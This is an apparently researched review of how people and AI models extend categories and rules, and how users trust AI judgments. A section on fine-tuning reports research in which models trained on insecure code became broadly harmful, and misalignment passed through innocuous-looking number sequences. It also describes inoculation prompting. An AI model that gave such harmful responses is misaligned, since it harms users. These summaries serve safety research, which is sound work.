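When people classify things from usage data, they seem to favor typical members of the category. Another 82 people rated how prototypical each item was as a vehicle and whether it was technically a vehicle. Classifications based on usage data correlated at 0.93 with the prototypicality ratings. Ordinary classifications correlated at only 0.72 with those ratings, but at 0.99 with judgments of whether the item was technically a vehicle. The comparison covered only ten items, but the result fits what people say about penguins and birds.

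Tobia found that 96 American judges classified vehicles much as law students and laypeople did, and all three groups were about evenly divided over canoes. An experiment with 2,835 people extended the comparison to ten terms, including "weapon", "labor" and "clothing", and the methods again often gave different results. Tobia estimates that dictionaries and usage data depart from ordinary judgment in 20–35% of cases on average, and in 80–100% for the hardest examples.

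These experiments tested whether people consider something a vehicle, but not whether they think it breaks a rule. A judge and a layperson could agree that an ambulance is a vehicle and still disagree about whether it may enter the park.

### The same cases given to language models

Language models learn largely from text people wrote, so they might favor typical cases or repeat published answers. To test for memorized answers, Nunes and colleagues gave 115 people and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, either published rule cases or matching new ones written after the models' training data ended.

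The rule's words and its purpose both affected every model's answers, in the new cases as well as the old. People relied slightly less on the words in the new cases, and so did all four models. The researchers had not expected this difference, so memorized answers can't easily explain why the models showed it too.

The researchers then tested four newer and smaller models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, with different instructions and answer scales. The correlations between the models' average ratings and people's were at least 0.78, with a median of 0.91.

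Such correlations are weaker evidence about hard cases than they seem, because half of the cases are easy ones in which words and purpose agree. Suppose people's average ratings for the four kinds of case in the table are 6.5, 5, 3 and 1.5 out of 7. If a model ignored purpose and answered 7, 7, 1 and 1, its ratings would still have a correlation of 0.92 with people's. The models in the study did respond to purpose, but Nunes and colleagues had to measure its effect separately to show this.

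The models' answers also varied less than people's. The researchers adjusted the randomness of the first four models to match human variation as closely as they could. The average standard deviation was still 0.57 to 0.70 for the models and 1.16 for people, though the difference wasn't statistically significant for two of the models. Asking a model the same question many times may therefore understate how much people disagree.

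Nunes and colleagues also told models either to answer within 4 seconds or to reflect for 15 seconds, although neither instruction changed how much computation a model could do. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash shifted their answers in the same direction as people. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 showed no reliable change, and other models changed in ways that people don't. The researchers argue that a model that applies rules well should ignore a time limit that doesn't affect it, so the most humanlike answer may not show the best grasp of a rule.

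Some models let users change how much the model reasons. In a test of five newer models of this kind, most applied rules in much the same way at every setting. Claude Sonnet 5 relied somewhat less on a rule's words as it reasoned more, with their effect falling from 79 percentage points to 69. People who have to wait rely more on the words, so extra thought could move this model and its user in opposite directions. However, the shift is small, and each setting had only about 60 runs.

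### Cases that the instructions don't list

Developers face the same choice between words and purpose when they write instructions for their own models. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, around five values. The most basic is faithfulness to human intent, and the others include harm minimization, honesty and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that more capable models need judgment in cases their instructions don't cover. Within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, models should serve what people value, and treat instructions as usually the clearest signal of what that is. On this approach, an instruction's words are strong evidence of its purpose, but other evidence can sometimes outweigh them.

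Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It generally prefers to develop a model's judgment and explain its reasons, because rules can't anticipate every situation and can defeat their purpose when a model follows them rigidly. It intends its few absolute prohibitions for flagrant cases and leaves uncertain ones to judgment, which resembles Hart's distinction between clear and doubtful cases. Anthropic also says that it uses words such as "good" and "ethical" in their ordinary sense, so it matters how people extend those words.

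Both documents describe what the companies want, so they aren't evidence of how the models actually extend moral terms.

### Whether moral terms need a different account

One view is that people extend moral terms in the same way as words for animals and tools. They decide whether a rule applies partly by what its words usually cover and partly by what the rule is for, and they classify artifacts on similar grounds. They also seem to identify the purposes of rules and objects in similar ways. For both, current practice matters more than original intention or moral value. On this view, "harm" is harder to extend than "cup" mainly because the relevant features are harder to see and people have more varied reasons for using the word.

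Critics of this view can point out that two people who disagree about whether bookends are furniture can usually leave the question unresolved, whereas two people who disagree about whether an assistant harmed a patient by withholding a diagnosis will expect each other to give reasons. Even if they agree on every fact and on how most people would classify the case, they may still ask whether that classification is right. The differences between countries that Hannikainen reports fit this view, because they came from the influence of people's moral appraisals.

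The experiments don't settle whether justification matters more for moral terms than for ordinary categories. They record people's verdicts, which could follow a rule's purpose whether or not people could defend them. Many of the experiments also state a purpose that hardly anyone would dispute, such as keeping a floor clean. A more direct test would show people good and bad arguments against their own answers, without adding any facts. If good arguments changed answers about "harm" much more than answers about "furniture", that would be evidence that justification matters more for moral terms. Similarity and purpose may predict people's first answers reasonably well, while justification may have more influence on which answers they stand by.

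### What "private" is for

An instruction to keep private information out of a report is a small rule. Suppose the user gives the usual three examples and adds that nobody should be able to use the report against an individual.

| Detail | A kind of detail the user listed? | Could someone use it against an individual? | Decision by purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home address | Yes | Yes | Leave out |
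| Company's switchboard number | Yes, if any phone number counts | No | Include |
| Daily running route | No | Yes | Leave out |
| Year the company was founded | No | No | Include |

The stated purpose settles both difficult cases. The switchboard number is like the service dog, and the running route is like the parrot. But if the user judges the assistant as the 200 volunteers judged rule-breakers, including the number will seem more like disobedience than including the route. The volunteers were judging other people's rules, though. A user who needs a useful report may care more about the purpose of an instruction they wrote themselves.

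People can share this purpose and still disagree about a case. A user who remembers a stalker reaching an employee through a published reception number may say the switchboard number is dangerous too. They may also disagree about the purpose itself. If the user's employer wants private details left out to comply with a law, the law's definition of "private" may matter more than the risk of misuse.

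The runner may also disagree with the user. A runner who posts the map online every morning might not mind seeing it in the report, while another might object even if the user saw no danger in it. The user can say what the instruction was for, but that doesn't settle whether including the map would be fair to the runner.

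## How closely current AI models match human extensions

In Nunes and colleagues' experiments, language models' average judgments about broken rules closely tracked people's. But a match on one task doesn't show how well models match people in general. Several recent studies compare many models with people on a wider range of items, and others examine how far a model extends what it has learned after further training.

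### Fifty models on 258 experiments

The broadest comparison is *CogGym*, which covers 50 language models released between April 2024 and April 2026 and 258 experiments on common-sense reasoning from 100 papers. The models received instructions and questions closely matched to those people saw, and answered each question ten times.

The main score, R², is the square of the correlation between people's average answers and the model's. It is 1 if the two sets of averages have an exact linear relationship and 0 if they have no linear relationship. A model can score 1 even if its answers differ from people's. For example, R² is 1 if people rate four cases 20, 40, 60 and 80 and a model rates them 60, 70, 80 and 90. But if ratings above 50 counted as membership, the model would include all four cases and people would include only two.

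The researchers estimated the human ceiling by splitting the participants in each experiment into random halves, comparing the halves, and correcting for their smaller size.

| Material | Random answers | Best model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.92 |

The ceilings come from 172 of the experiments because the others lacked suitable data. On nearly the same subset, the best model scores were 0.60, 0.53 and 0.23, so the gap isn't due to the choice of experiments.

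The researchers also repeated 15 experiments with 521 new participants. The new averages matched the original ones with a mean R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In three experiments, Gemini matched the original participants better than the new participants did. In two others, its R² was 0.21 or less.

Only part of *CogGym* concerns categories. It covers many topics, including how objects move and what other people know, and does not give concept learning a separate score. Even within a topic, a model can match people almost perfectly in one experiment and hardly at all in another. The 0.59 figure is therefore a rough guide to how well the best model reproduces common-sense judgments, and the match for category extension could be higher or lower.

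The researchers reject another possible explanation, that models differ from people because they are right more often. In the 11 experiments that reported accuracy, people averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, and Gemini's answers were more like people's in the experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. Most of the other experiments ask for judgments that have no answer key, such as how much someone is to blame.

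The first reason is fairly weak because it rests on 11 experiments from a collection that the researchers built around tasks people do well. Those experiments don't show what happens when people are inconsistent, as they were about whether car seats are furniture. The second reason applies more directly to everyday categories, since there is no answer key for whether bookends are furniture.

As in Nunes and colleagues' experiments, models' answers vary less than people's. Over repeated runs, GPT-5.2 showed 72% as much variation as people, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38% and Claude Opus 10%. Models matched people more closely when the researchers asked them to estimate how a group of people would answer. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the median distance between Gemini's answers and people's on text fell from 0.29 to 0.11, compared with an average distance of 0.05 between two halves of the human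 participants. To predict how many users would call a running route private, an assistant should therefore probably estimate that share directly rather than count its own repeated answers.

Larger models tend to match people better, but the match has improved much more slowly than scores in mathematics and coding. Models released since April 2026 may do better on *CogGym*, but their progress in mathematics isn't good evidence that they do.

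### Images that make classifiers disagree

An average score can hide differences in where two systems draw a boundary. Suppose two image classifiers agree with people on the same 95 of 100 photographs but disagree with each other on the other five. Their total scores would differ by at most five points, even if one matched people on all five and the other on none.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) built a test entirely from such cases. They used four "robust" classifiers, which had been trained to keep the same label despite tiny changes to an image. Earlier studies had found that this training makes classifiers more like human and animal vision in some ways.

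For each image, the researchers picked two classifiers and two categories, such as "lion" and "race car". A search program repeatedly adjusted the input to an image generator to find a picture that one classifier would confidently label a lion and the other a race car. This produced 1,008 images. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each image.

| What predicted a person's choice | How often it was right |
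|---|---|
| The four classifiers, on images built to divide them | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same four, on images built to divide other classifiers | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust classifiers, on all the images | 60.7–73.2% |
| The majority of the other nine people | 85.0–86.8% |

The design forces part of the result in the first row. When two classifiers choose different labels, a person choosing between those labels agrees with exactly one classifier, so the four scores must average about 50%.

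None of the four classifiers was reliably closer to people than the others, even on images on which all ten people agreed, where the classifiers scored between 45.3% and 54.5%. One classifier could have done much better than the rest. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people who shared one classifier's boundaries, apart from a realistic amount of noise, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%.

The 17 other classifiers are a fairer measure of the general gap between models and people, because the researchers didn't build any of the images to mislead them. On average, they agreed with a person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust classifiers did not reliably match people more closely.

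The study used unusual images, so it doesn't show how often such disagreements arise with ordinary photographs. It also tested image classifiers that choose from a fixed list of labels, and general assistants may behave differently. The method could still help people compare assistants. For example, a company choosing between two could collect the details that only one would remove from a report, and have its staff judge just those.

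### What comes to mind for abstract words

Words such as "justice" and "private" have no typical shape or texture to compare. To study what language models associate with abstract words, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 models to list four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 nouns, as people had done in an earlier experiment. They sorted the answers into four kinds: the senses and movement, feelings and inner states, social life, and word associations.

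Models gave more word associations than people did and mentioned feelings and inner states less often. The researchers also measured whether the words that drew many answers of one kind from people drew many of that kind from models. The best model's average correlation with people was about 0.37, against an estimated human ceiling of about 0.97. In a second experiment, with a different list of words and different kinds of answer, the correlation was 0.33 and the ceiling was 0.91. Larger models were not reliably closer to people.

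Models matched people much better when the question named what to consider. In another experiment, models rated how strongly they related 751 nouns to each of 14 dimensions, including emotion, morality and color. The best correlation with people's ratings was about 0.76, against a ceiling of about 0.89, and larger models did better. Squaring the best correlation from each experiment, to make it roughly comparable with *CogGym*'s scores, gives 0.14 for free listing and 0.58 for ratings.

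Neither task involves judging whether a particular case counts as justice. But if Koriat and Sorka are right that people judge membership by whatever considerations come to mind, a model that starts from different considerations may reach different answers. Asked whether a running route counts as private, a user might imagine being followed, while a model might start from words that often appear near "private". Telling the model to consider how the runner would feel might bring its answers closer to the user's, though Chlapanis and colleagues didn't test this on membership judgments.

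### Recognizing a bird without a labeled picture

Someone who has read that a cassowary is a bird can call the first one they see a bird, as long as they recognize it as a cassowary. In *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can also apply category knowledge learned from language to pictures.

Researchers connected a small language model to an image model that had never processed text, and trained only the connection. The training questions asked about specific categories, such as whether a picture showed a parrot. In the strictest version, no training question mentioned birds or any of the other 52 broad categories. The combined model still did better than chance when the researchers asked whether a new picture showed a bird. Because the image model had learned no words, the link between "parrot"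 and "bird" must have come from the language model.

The model extended "bird" only when the things with bird names looked somewhat alike, so it was not just following a rule that anything called a crow is a bird. The researchers tested this by retraining it with scrambled labels. It did no better than chance on broad categories when "crow" went with pictures of kayaks and "cardinal" with pictures of hummus. The scrambling made almost no difference when they swapped labels only within a category, so that "crow" went with penguins and "cardinal" with eagles.

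The model also did better on broad categories whose members look more alike. This suggests such models may have more trouble with a category like furniture, whose members vary widely in appearance, than with birds. However, Xu and colleagues mostly tested very small language models and had no human comparison group, so their results show one way a model can extend a category but not how closely it matches people.

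### Training choices that bring models closer to people

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, looked for features that distinguish more humanlike models from the rest. They asked 77 open models which of two objects was more similar to a third, using 128 objects such as a lion, a banjo and a car. They used each model's 35,000 answers to build a map that placed similar objects close together, then compared it with a map based on 4.7 million judgments from 12,340 people.

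The strongest predictor of a humanlike map was instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Models with wider internal layers and models that can process longer texts also matched people better. Once the researchers accounted for these features, the total number of parameters did not help predict the match. *CogGym* found that larger models match people better, but it adjusted only for release date. The two findings are compatible because larger models usually have wider layers.

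These are correlations, and developers who tune their models may also do other things differently. The evidence is better for a few model families whose developers released versions from before and after each stage of training. In these families, the match with people tended to improve when developers trained the model on example answers and then on preferences between answers. Training on problems with checkable solutions had less effect.

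Chang Ortega and colleagues compared image networks that differed only in the balance between learning to label pictures and learning what pictures look like, so they could tell whether that balance caused the differences in results. Networks that mixed the two goals matched people more closely in all six comparisons, not only on shape bias.

The best training mixture depended on which human behavior the network was compared with. Networks best matched which parts of a picture people use to recognize an object when learning what pictures look like had a weight of 30%. They best matched how people's answers divide over ambiguous pictures when that weight was 80%. A developer who wants a network to draw boundaries where people do may therefore have to train it differently from one who wants it to use the same evidence as people.

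### Learning too little or too much from new examples

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can change how far a model extends what it has learned. In *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, Han and McClelland (2025) taught people and models the same invented ranking of five famous Americans by chess ability. The training sentences compared neighbors in the ranking, such as Lincoln and Einstein, and always named each pair in the same order. The test then reversed the order and asked about people further apart in the ranking.

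The 54 people who had learned the sentences well answered about 88% of the test questions correctly. Fine-tuned models scored about 76%, although they answered every question from the lesson correctly. The models did no better than chance on reversed sentences. One model was almost perfect when the researchers put the ranking in its prompt, so it could reason about the ranking but hadn't learned it in a usable form from the sentences. The models were versions of Llama 3 and an early DeepSeek model, and current ones may do better.

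Fine-tuning can also make a model generalize far more widely than the examples seem to justify. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on computer code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic and otherwise harmful responses to prompts unrelated to code. This broader change is called emergent misalignment. It didn't appear when the training code was secure, or when the examples presented insecure code as educational.

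The effect of an educational purpose fits the Bayesian idea that the reason for an example affects what a learner should conclude from it. Code with hidden flaws could be an example of "insecure code" or of "harming the person who asked", but the second reading doesn't fit if the person wants the flaws for a class. People might judge character similarly, since a programmer who secretly plants flaws seems less trustworthy in other matters too. But a person who copied out such code as an exercise probably wouldn't start giving toxic advice.

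Inoculation prompting uses this effect deliberately. During fine-tuning, developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior, and they remove it when people use the model. One of two 2025 papers titled *Inoculation Prompting* explains the method with a simple model, which comes to this:

- Level after training = starting level + *k* × (level in the examples − level the instruction produces by itself)

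*k* is the share of the change that carries over when the instruction is absent. Suppose a model writes insecure code 5% of the time, all the training examples are insecure, and *k* is 1. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the rate by 95 points, to 100%. If an instruction to write insecure code already produces it 80% of the time, training with that instruction adds only 20 points, and the rate without the instruction ends up at 25%. Asking for good behavior would reduce how much of it the model learns in the same way, so the instruction should ask only for what the developers don't want the model to learn.

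The other *Inoculation Prompting* paper (2025) found that the instruction has to fit the behavior in the examples. It also found that suppressing one trait can affect others. For example, an instruction meant to stop a model from learning to write in Spanish also changed how much it learned to write in capitals. The experiments used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

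A behavior trained in one setting can also spread to others. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, describe a case reported by OpenAI in which a chatbot rewarded for creature metaphors under a "nerdy" persona began mentioning goblins in other conversations. To study such cases, they fine-tuned 120 models, covering two base models, four behaviors and 15 system prompts (standing instructions that come before a conversation). They measured how much more often each behavior occurred under its training prompt than under other prompts.

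A behavior learned under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts. The further a prompt had moved the model's internal state from its usual one before training, the more the behavior tended to stay confined to that prompt, with correlations of 0.72 for one base model and 0.59 for the other. In another experiment, the researchers first trained a model to respond to a "playful" prompt as it would with no prompt. They then trained it under that prompt to praise users who had offered correct solutions, and tested how often it confirmed wrong ones. That rate differed by 5.6 points between the training prompt and other prompts, compared with 26 points without the first step. This is evidence that closeness to the usual state causes some of the spread, though the base models were small.

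If a company fine-tuned an assistant on its edited reports under an ordinary prompt, the assistant might therefore remove phone numbers from a contact list too. Reading the training examples wouldn't be enough to rule this out. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that the same insecure-code training made some saved versions of a model more misaligned and others slightly safer, depending on when researchers saved them during the model's original training.

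Some training examples may contain nothing a person could recognize as harmful. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it generate number sequences. They removed any sequence that contained a number with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned. People couldn't have extended "harmful" in this way, because they would have seen only ordinary numbers.

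### Where agreement is high and where it breaks

Studdiford and colleagues found that models matched people most closely on concrete things and typical category members, and less closely on words with several meanings. McCloskey and Glucksberg found that people also agree with one another most about clear cases. A model's match with people on common examples is therefore weak evidence that it will match them on borderline cases, where its user most needs to know what people would say.

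Agreement is also lower when a model has to choose what to consider, as in Chlapanis and colleagues' listing task. A model that matched people may stop doing so after fine-tuning, even on matters the training examples never mentioned. An assistant could classify a home address as private, as nearly everyone would, and still differ from its user about the running route. Its answer about the route could also change after its developer trains it on something else.

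Asking a second language model may not reveal the problem. In *CogGym*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to match people well or badly on the same experiments, and Chlapanis and colleagues found that models' associations resembled one another's more than they resembled people's. By contrast, the 17 robust image classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people. Disagreement between two classifiers can therefore be a sign that an image is a difficult case. But if two assistants agree that the running route can stay in the report, their user should still ask a few colleagues.

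## Whether people accept AI judgments more when they resemble human ones

If an assistant treats the same things as private that its user does, the user will have little to object to. It is harder to predict how the user will react when they disagree. A user who has seen the assistant make understandable mistakes might trust it more, and so accept an answer that the user wouldn't have given. Most of the evidence on this comes from experiments on predictions and advice, where answers are right or wrong, rather than on extending a category.

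### Equally accurate advisers with different mistakes

*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) reports the most direct test. It used three yes-or-no tasks: judging from a photograph whether someone was over 21, predicting from a defendant's record whether they would commit another crime within two years, and predicting from a summary of a speed date whether one person wanted to see the other again.

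First, 305 people each judged all 50 cases from one task, which showed which cases people tend to get wrong. The researchers then built decision aids by reversing some of the correct answers. Human-like aids were wrong only on the cases people found hardest, and anti-human-like aids only on the cases people found easiest. Other aids made mistakes at random. For each task, the researchers made one set of aids as accurate as a majority vote of people (60% to 76%) and another set 84% accurate.

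Another 596 people each worked through 50 cases with one aid. They gave an answer, saw the aid's answer, and could then change their own. For the first 25 cases, they learned whether they and the aid were right. For the last 25, they got no feedback but won or lost 10 cents on each answer.

People rated the human-like aids about 0.4 points more useful and 0.6 points more predictable than the anti-human-like ones on a five-point scale. They also thought the human-like aids were about 6 percentage points more accurate, although both kinds were equally accurate. Compared with the random aids, the human-like ones were reliably rated higher only on predictability. People therefore seem to have penalized strange mistakes more than they rewarded familiar ones.

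The table shows how people responded to the advice.

| | Human-like aid | Random aid | Anti-human-like aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the aid disagreed with the person's first answer | 26% | 44% | 57% |
| How often the person then switched to the aid's answer | 43% | 31% | 26% |
| Switches to the aid's answer, as a share of all cases | 11% | 14% | 15% |

People were 17 percentage points more likely to take advice that disagreed with their own answer when it came from a human-like aid than from an anti-human-like one. But the anti-human-like aids disagreed with people more than twice as often, so they changed more answers overall. They also improved people's accuracy slightly more, though the evidence for this is borderline.

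Resemblance also made people more likely to accept bad advice. People who had answered correctly switched to a human-like aid's wrong answer an estimated 34% of the time, compared with 12% for an anti-human-like aid. People who had answered incorrectly switched to the right answer an estimated 47% of the time with the human-like aid and 36% with the anti-human-like one.

These differences may have arisen because participants switched when they were unsure of their own answers, rather than because they trusted the aid. An aid that matches the majority's accuracy and is wrong only where most people are wrong always gives the majority answer. It can therefore disagree only with people who gave the minority answer, and Koriat and Sorka found that people are less confident in minority answers. The anti-human-like aids more often disagreed with people who had given the majority answer. Researchers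 could separate the two explanations by showing people different kinds of mistakes in the first half of the experiment and giving everyone identical advice in the second.

### Mistakes that seem unreasonable

Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, studied a task closer to categorization. They showed 225 people the output of fictitious classifiers that sorted shoppers' sentences as being about a laptop or a jacket. A sentence about pockets and a hood is easy to sort, but one that mentions only buying something new and cheap could refer to either.

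Three of the classifiers were right 73% of the time, but one made its mistakes on easy sentences, one on difficult sentences, and one on sentences that people couldn't sort at all. The harder the misclassified sentences were for people, the more accurate the classifier seemed. Even a classifier with no mistakes seemed less accurate when some of the sentences it classified were hard or impossible for people to sort. An assistant may likewise get little credit for matching the official answer in borderline cases, because some users will think the official answer is wrong.

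Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that unreasonable mistakes can drive people away. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real conversations in which a parenting chatbot had misunderstood the question. They illustrate the difference between reasonable and unreasonable mistakes with a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy. Neither an answer about where to install the seat nor one about baby food would help, but the first mistake is understandable and the second is baffling.

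Other parents had rated the two sets of answers as equally useless. Even so, 49% of the people who saw the more reasonable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the less reasonable ones. Few people in either group then used the chatbot, but the rate was higher among those who saw the more reasonable mistakes (3.3%, compared with 1.3%). Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, so the less reasonable mistakes gave people too low an opinion of it.

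Dreyfuss and Raux think people judge AI systems as they would judge a person, whose failure on an easy task suggests low ability. Making a system seem more human can strengthen this habit. In another of their experiments, 117 people repeatedly chose whether to give math problems to a person or to an AI system that did better than people on hard problems but worse on easy ones. When the system had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of people ended up giving it all the problems, and 55% correctly gave it only the hard ones. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", those figures were 15% and 73%.

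A more recent experiment found no clear evidence that people penalize mistakes on easy tasks. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written descriptions. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. People then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

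The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents when the tool had failed on simple diagrams and 25 when it had failed on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .16). An exploratory analysis suggests that the kind of mistake did matter to people who rarely read or watch anything about AI. People who follow the subject may have learned to expect AI to perform unevenly.

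Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may care more about whether they can predict a tool's failures than about whether those failures resemble human ones. For example, people rely on calculators for arithmetic even though calculators can't hold a conversation. In their experiment, "fails on simple diagrams" was about as easy to learn as "fails on complex diagrams". Their suggestion also fits the finding that predictability was the only rating on which human-like aids clearly beat random ones. Users might therefore keep trusting an assistant with an odd but obvious blind spot, such as never recognizing private information in maps.

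### What one answer leads people to expect from the next

People can't check everything an AI system might do, so they extrapolate from the answers they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls this the human generalization function, which describes how likely someone thinks a model is to answer one question correctly after seeing its answer to another.

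The researchers collected 18,972 judgments on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to arithmetic. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, on the judgments to find pairs that were more likely to change people's estimates, which it could predict fairly well. BERT also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

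A stronger model can produce worse results if it leads people to rely on it for cases it gets wrong. Suppose an assistant has to check 80 written details and 20 maps for private information. Assistant A gets all the written details right and all the maps wrong. Its user soon notices and checks the maps personally, so none of the assistant's mistakes reach the report. Assistant B gets all the written details and ten of the maps right. Its user happens to see it handle two maps well and trusts it with the rest, so ten mistakes reach the report. B is at least as accurate as A on every item, but it is the worse choice if a mistake harms the user more than a correct decision helps.

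Vafa and colleagues measured how well people's expectations fit eight models. For each question, the score depends on *b*, the chance that a person gives the model of being right:

- If the model is right: *b*
- If the model is wrong: α(1 − *b*)

They then averaged the scores and divided by the highest possible average. The weight α is the harm of relying on a wrong answer relative to the benefit of relying on a right one. If α is 1, it makes sense to rely on the model whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If α is 99, the person should be at least 99% sure the model is right before relying on it.

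| Model | Rely on it if at least 50% sure | At least 90% sure | At least 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models when mistakes carried a small penalty and the worst when they carried a very large one. However, the differences in the last column are tiny. At that threshold, the score depends almost entirely on questions the model got wrong, and the scores imply that people would have given both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of getting those questions right. The researchers also used BERT's predictions of people's expectations and only 500 sampled pairs of questions. The table is better evidence that people are overconfident about every model on the questions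 it gets wrong than that they are more overconfident about stronger models.

Nobody seems to have repeated this measurement on current models, which are far more capable than GPT-4. They make fewer mistakes, but people may also trust them with more tasks. The result will depend on whether the remaining mistakes occur where people expect them. In one of the 2024 examples, Llama 2 correctly worked out which position a soccer player ended up in after several swaps, then got an almost identical question wrong.

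People may also assume that an AI system shares their categories. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) reports that people by default expected an image classifier to see what they saw. Examples, or maps of which parts of a picture had influenced the classifier, helped them distinguish its judgment from their own. A user who sees an assistant correctly remove a home address may assume that it shares their whole idea of "private", even if the two agree only on obvious cases.

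### Agreement without better answers

People sometimes accept an AI system's judgment just because they saw it before settling on their own. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied 410 people doing labeling tasks with several plausible answers. Seeing a language model's suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and they adopted the suggestions often enough to change the overall distribution of labels. When the researchers used these labels to grade language models, the models scored higher. Researchers testing whether a model extends a category as people do therefore need answers from people who haven't seen the model's.

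Explanations can also increase agreement, whether or not that agreement is justified. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested models that identify features a person can understand and then use them to reach an answer. In one study, 104 people played blackjack with a model that read the cards and suggested moves. Some saw only the suggestions, some also saw the features they were based on, such as the total value of their cards, and some could change those features to see whether the suggestion changed.

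Among people with the more accurate model, seeing the features raised agreement with it from 80% to 85% and the share of correct moves from 85% to 91%. People agreed with the model on 87% of the moves for which they had changed a feature and 77% of the others, but changing features did not significantly improve their play. The researchers conclude that this kind of involvement can lead people to trust a model too much.

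The evidence for that conclusion is limited. People changed features on only about 60 moves, and they chose when to do it. The researchers also counted a match with any suggestion the model made before or after the change, which gave people more chances to agree. In a second study, 12 dermatology experts diagnosed skin conditions from images. They agreed with the model's original diagnosis 66% of the time when they changed a feature and 82% when they didn't. The model was right about 70% of the images, so the experts may have trusted it too much when they didn't change anything.

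Helping to build an AI system might have a stronger effect. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), Fell describes how 12 people in the UK each helped design an agent to answer questions about home energy on their behalf. A language model wrote a description of each person from a survey. In an interview of about an hour, the person corrected the description, compared the agent's answers with their own in three scenarios, and had the agent adjusted if the answers were too different.

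Ten of the 12 people strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. But when people and their agents separately answered questions about new scenarios, their agreement ranged from almost none to complete. The agents' answers were also more alike than the people's. Some people chose "neither" when asked whether they supported or opposed a proposal, but no agent did. In every pair that took opposite sides on a proposal to slow electric car charging when little renewable power was available, the agent supported it and the person opposed it.

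Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". Participants had seen their agents improve on a few test questions but never saw the later comparison. Participants may also have liked the agents because they helped make them, or because general statements seem personal when they come with a personal description. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that taking part caused the trust. Many of the questions were new to the participants, who may not have had settled preferences for an agent to match.

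Some participants came to prefer the agent's answer to their own. One had said that cheaper energy for struggling households should depend on when they use it. The agent pointed out that such households may find it hard to change their habits. The participant then decided that the agent had captured what they really wanted. This is close to endorsement in the strict sense, because the participant had seen both the case and a reason. But the participant may also have been polite, or wanted to seem considerate to the interviewer. Asking again some weeks later, without showing the agent's answer, would help distinguish these explanations.

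People can also reject good judgments. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, had 373 people judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true, with the help of a fictitious lie detector. When a detector with 89% accuracy called an account deceptive, people's ratings were on average 17 points closer to "truthful" than the detector's on a 100-point scale. When it called an account truthful, their ratings were only 3 points closer to "deceptive" than the detector's. Given one true and one false account, the detector alone would have rated the true one as more truthful 90% of the time, but the people using it did so only 76% of the time.

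Loconte and colleagues also report that people moved further from the detector's accusations when it was more confident. This is partly arithmetic, since someone who ignored the detector and always chose the middle of the scale would show the same pattern. The difference between accusations and acquittals is harder to explain this way. The researchers suggest that people normally assume others are honest and that calling someone a liar has negative social consequences. People may therefore need more persuasion to accept "lie" or "harassment" from an AI system than "furniture", even if the system applies all three words equally well.

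### Asking whether an AI system's category decision is right

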